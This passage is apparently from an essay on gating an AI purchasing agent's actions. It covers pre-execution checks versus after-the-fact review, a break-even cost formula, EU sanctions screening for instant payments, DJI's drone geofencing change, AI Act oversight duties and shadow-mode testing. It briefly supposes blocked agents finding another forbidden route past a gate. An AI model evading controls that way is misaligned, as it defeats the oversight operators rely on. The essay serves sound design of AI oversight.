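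A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), works this out mathematically. A firm spends *x* on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, *a*(*x*). If an accident would cause harm *h*, the best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *a*(*x*) × *h*.

A firm with assets *w* and a chance *t* of being sued instead minimises

*x* + *a*(*x*) × *t* × min(*h*, *w*).

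Suppose an accident would cause $20,000 of harm, but the firm has only $6,000 and victims sue half the time. The firm will take only as much care as it would if the harm were $3,000. A regulator can require more care, but it doesn't know how much harm each firm's accident would cause, so it sets one standard to suit the average risk. As a result, safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

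Shavell shows that combining a safety standard with lawsuits is usually best. The standard can then be lower than it would be without lawsuits, because the threat of being sued makes the more dangerous firms exceed it. Lawsuits add nothing if that threat is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, and the standard is unnecessary if victims always sue and firms can always pay.

A gate's fixed limit, like the regulator's standard, suits the average case better than individual ones. The retailer could therefore set a looser limit where review works well, for example by raising the approval threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 for suppliers that accept free cancellations. But the firms in the model take more care because they fear having to pay, and a purchasing agent doesn't, so a looser limit is safe only if reviewers cancel the bad orders in time and correct the agent.

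The state can also penalise a dangerous act before it causes harm. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) gives the example of an act that is worth $50 to the person who commits it and causes $1,000 of harm one time in ten. A penalty that applies only after harm must be at least $500 to offset the $50 gain, so it can't deter anyone whose assets are less than that. A penalty for the act itself can deter someone with as little as $50. Reviewers can similarly look for every order that lacked approval, including those that turned out well, and so find the fault before it causes a loss.

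Cost alone can determine whether to check an action beforehand or review it afterwards. Shavell notes that fencing a reservoir is cheaper than hiring guards to catch polluters, but that putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be absurdly expensive.

### A break-even rule

An operator can compare the costs directly. On average, a check before execution pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* × (1 − *q*) > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C* + *k*.

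The left side is the loss the check prevents per proposed action. A share *p* of actions are violations, and the check catches a share *r* of them. Each violation causes a loss *L*, but review would have recovered a share *q* of it, so only the rest counts as loss prevented by the check. The right side is the cost of the check per proposed action. The check wrongly blocks a share *f* of the acceptable actions at a cost of *C* each, and every check costs *k* to run.

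Two hypothetical orders are each of a type that is forbidden 1 percent of the time. For both types, the check catches 90 percent of forbidden orders and wrongly blocks 2 percent of permitted ones. Each wrong block costs $300, and each check costs five cents.

| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a violation (*L*) | $20,000 | $500 |
| Share that review would recover (*q*) | 60% | 95% |
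| Loss prevented per order | $72 | $0.23 |
| Cost of the check per order | $5.99 | $5.99 |

Checking the large order clearly saves the retailer money. It would still do so if only one order in 1,100 were forbidden, or if the check wrongly blocked 24 percent of acceptable orders. Checking the small order would lose money unless more than a fifth of orders were forbidden, so the retailer should review small orders afterwards instead.

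Almost all of the $5.99 comes from false blocks. A check with no false blocks, such as a search of an accurate supplier list, would cost five cents and be worth running even on the small order. The smallest loss that justifies a check therefore depends heavily on how accurate the check is.

| Share of the loss that review would recover | Smallest loss worth checking, 2% false blocks | Smallest loss worth checking, 0.1% false blocks |
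|---|---|---|
| None | $666 | $39 |
| 60% | $1,664 | $96 |
| 95% | $13,311 | $771 |

The same formula applies to a manager's check. If she spends five minutes on each large order and her time costs $60 an hour, *k* rises to $5. Suppose she wrongly refuses 2 percent of acceptable orders and catches only 13.6 percent of forbidden ones, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. Her check then prevents $10.88 of losses per order and costs $10.94. Having her check only the few orders that software has flagged is much better value.

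### The figures that are hardest to know

The cost of running a check is easy to measure, and an operator can estimate how many blocks are false by having someone read the refusals. The harm from a false block varies more. If the agent retries successfully, the block causes a delay of only a few seconds, but a clinic waiting for medicine could lose far more than $300.

The violation rate and the share caught are harder to estimate, because both depend on violations that nobody has found. The recoverable share may be the hardest, because it depends on how quickly reviewers notice an error and whether the supplier cooperates, and an operator with a good gate has few past errors to learn from. Past losses can also be a poor guide to *L*. Knight Capital's earlier trading error cost it less than 2 percent of what its 2012 error did.

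The operator often needs only a rough estimate of the violation rate, though. For the large order, the check is worth running whether violations make up 0.1 percent of orders or 1 percent. If a check is worth running at some plausible rates but not at others, it is worth drawing a larger random sample before deciding.

The formula compares averages, so a check that loses money on average may still be justified if it prevents rare, very large losses. The formula also assumes that a blocked agent doesn't find another way to commit the violation. If half of the blocked agents found another forbidden route that the gate missed, the check would prevent only half as much.

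For the retailer, these considerations suggest the following division.

| | Review could recover most of the loss | Review could recover little |
|---|---|---|
| Available facts settle the question | Check automatically if false blocks are rare, such as a search of the supplier list | Block automatically, such as a payment above the budget |
| Someone has to use judgement | Review afterwards, such as whether a returnable purchase was useful | Hold for a person, such as a long contract with a new supplier |

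### Sanctions checks on instant payments

Sometimes an operator can keep a check but run it separately from the action. European banks must freeze the assets of people and companies under certain EU sanctions. Many banks used to compare both parties to every transfer with the sanctions lists. According to *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), this flagged a very high number of transfers, most of which did not involve anyone on the lists.

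When a transfer takes a day, a bank has time to investigate a false match. An instant payment in euros has to reach the recipient within ten seconds, so banks had no time to investigate flagged payments and rejected them. In the break-even formula, *f* was high, and every false match led to a refused payment.

Since 9 January 2025, banks that offer instant payments have had to screen their own customers at least once a day, and immediately whenever the relevant sanctions change. They may not repeat this screening on either party during an instant payment; each party's own bank has already done it. A bank can therefore resolve a doubtful match once, with more than ten seconds to do it, instead of having to resolve it again during every payment.

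This works because whether someone is on a sanctions list doesn't depend on the payment. A daily check of customers would not detect an unusual amount or a suspicious series of transfers, but the regulation leaves banks free to act on money-laundering rules and other kinds of sanctions during a payment. The weakness of daily checks is that a bank that is slow to apply a new listing could let prohibited payments through. To deter this, the law requires the maximum fine for companies that break the screening rule to be at least 10 percent of annual turnover.

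The same regulation also requires the bank to compare the recipient's name with the account number before a customer authorises a transfer. The bank must warn the customer of a mismatch, but it may not stop them from going ahead. The customer may know that a business uses another name. But if the customer has set a maximum amount for instant payments, the bank must refuse any payment above it. Comparing two amounts leaves little room for a false match, and the customer can change the limit at any time.

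The regulation includes no figures for false matches or the payments they blocked. Banks must report the share of transfers they reject because of these sanctions, and the European Commission must assess by 9 October 2028 whether the new system prevents unnecessary rejections. Until then, the case for the system is based mainly on reasoning rather than data.

The retailer could screen its suppliers in the same way, checking each one daily and whenever the approved list changes, and giving the agent a current list of suppliers it may use. The retailer would still need to check the amount of each order, the budget and the warehouse space when the order goes out.

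### Drones without hard limits

DJI, a Chinese company that makes many of the drones flown in the United States, replaced a hard limit on where its drones could fly there with a warning. Since 2013, its software had used *geofencing*, a virtual boundary on a map, to keep drones out of places such as airports and prisons. From 13 January 2025, its American flight apps showed the former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts pilots but lets them continue (DJI, 2025).

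DJI gave reasons that favour review over checks. It had introduced the limits voluntarily when there were few drone rules. Since then, regulators had published official maps, pilots had learned more, and drones had begun broadcasting their identity through Remote ID, which makes offenders easier to find. DJI had already made the same change in several European countries. The US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association noted that DJI announced the change ten days after the US government took a step towards banning its drones, but DJI denied any political motive.

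Critics doubted that a warning would do as much as the flight limit. IDGA's *DJI removes key flight restriction software in US* quotes Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, who expected that removing the limit could have an enormous effect, especially on pilots who know little about restricted airspace. In Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates*, a practitioner recalls a case in which the limit delayed a take-off long enough for police to find the pilot and explain the rules. A pilot can dismiss an alert and take off without that delay.

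A 2018 study supports the critics. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University compared drone flights in Florida with DJI's zones, and AVweb reports that they concluded only zones that restricted flight did much to deter pilots. The hard limits were not perfect either. According to AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger*, geofencing may have stopped two of the drones detected near Daytona Beach's airport, but others flew in a zone that required proof of authorisation, and the researchers could not find out why.

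Nobody has measured the effect of the 2025 change. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), predicts more flights into protected airspace, but its data end before the change. Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026) gives the number of drone sightings that pilots and others reported near US airports: 617 in the second quarter of 2025 and 601 in the same quarter of 2026. Both quarters came after the change, so comparing them can't show its effect, and many of the sightings remain unconfirmed. The doubling in the title compares spring with winter, when fewer people fly drones.

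ASSURE's data cast doubt on whether catching pilots afterwards can replace the limits. Remote ID receivers have a short range, and most flights end before anyone could intervene. The chance of a penalty is therefore low, and a drone's owner could not pay for a damaged airliner. In Shavell's terms, both factors favour a limit before take-off. The Independent (2025) reported that experts wanted the FAA to consider requiring all manufacturers to build in such limits.

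A hard limit also creates extra work for people who are allowed to act. Pilots with permission to fly near an airport had to send DJI proof before it would unlock their drones. DJI could have kept the limit and made unlocking faster. The European payment rules kept a check that covered the same people, whereas DJI's change left the decision to the pilot. An operator whose gate blocks too much good work can likewise move the check, make exceptions easier or reduce the gate to a warning.

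### What the law asks for

The law rarely requires a company to check every action of an AI agent. The main requirements of the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those used to select job applicants, judge creditworthiness or run critical infrastructure. A purchasing agent that orders cartons is probably not high-risk.

For high-risk systems, the Act asks for both kinds of control.

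- **Logs.** The system must record relevant events automatically, and the company using it must generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- **Oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's output well enough to disregard or override it, and be able to stop the system. The company using it must give this job to people with suitable training and authority.
- **Monitoring.** The provider must keep collecting data on how the system performs after sale, and the company using it must watch for risks and report serious incidents.

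These duties don't generally require a check before the system acts. *Article 14 at runtime* argues that effective oversight of an agent requires a recorded decision to allow each consequential action, refuse it or send it to a person. That is one reading of the law, not official guidance, and the post accepts that the Act prescribes no technical design. The Act does require a check before action in one narrow case. If a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical trait, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

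As first adopted, the Act applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, the date Kaptein and colleagues relied on, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. An operator needs to confirm which date now applies to its system.

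Other laws can be stricter about particular actions. US brokers must have controls that stop certain orders before they reach the market, and European banks must refuse an instant payment above the customer's limit. A company has to follow such rules regardless of the break-even formula's result.

### Starting in log-only mode

Before a new gate blocks anything, an operator can run it in *log-only mode*, also called shadow mode. The gate records the decision it would have made on each proposed action, but the action goes ahead regardless. Replaying rules on old logs is quicker, but a live run also shows whether the gate gets current data and responds in time.

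Suppose the retailer does this for a week with 10,080 orders and the error rates from the break-even example. The gate would flag about 91 of the 101 forbidden orders and about 200 acceptable ones. The retailer would need about 24 hours to read all 291 at five minutes each, and would find that only 31 percent should have been blocked. It could then see which rules cause most of the false blocks and rewrite those first.

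Finding the ten forbidden orders that the gate missed is much harder, because they are among almost 9,800 that it allowed. A random sample of 300 has a 27 percent chance of including at least one. Staff can also write forbidden orders as tests, but they should run these on a copy of the system, since a log-only gate would let them through to the supplier.

Some of the counts will be misleading. Under the retailer's weekly approval rule, a manager's approval resets the unapproved total. In log-only mode nobody approves anything, so after two $6,000 orders the total reaches $12,000 and doesn't reset, and the gate flags every later order until the first drops out of the seven-day window. Reviewers should count these flags as one event.

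Log-only mode also can't show how the agent responds to a refusal. To find out, the retailer can turn on blocking for one agent or one type of purchase, with someone available to release good orders that get blocked. It can then compare the work completed with that of the other agents.

While a rule is in log-only mode, the violations it detects still take effect. In the break-even example, the gate could have prevented about $72,000 in losses per 1,000 large orders. The retailer should therefore enforce a simple spending limit from the first day and hold flagged large orders for a manager. It can test less certain rules in log-only mode on purchases that are easy to reverse, and let each rule start blocking once its false blocks would cost less than the losses it would prevent. A changed rule should return to log-only mode first, unless the old version was letting through something serious.
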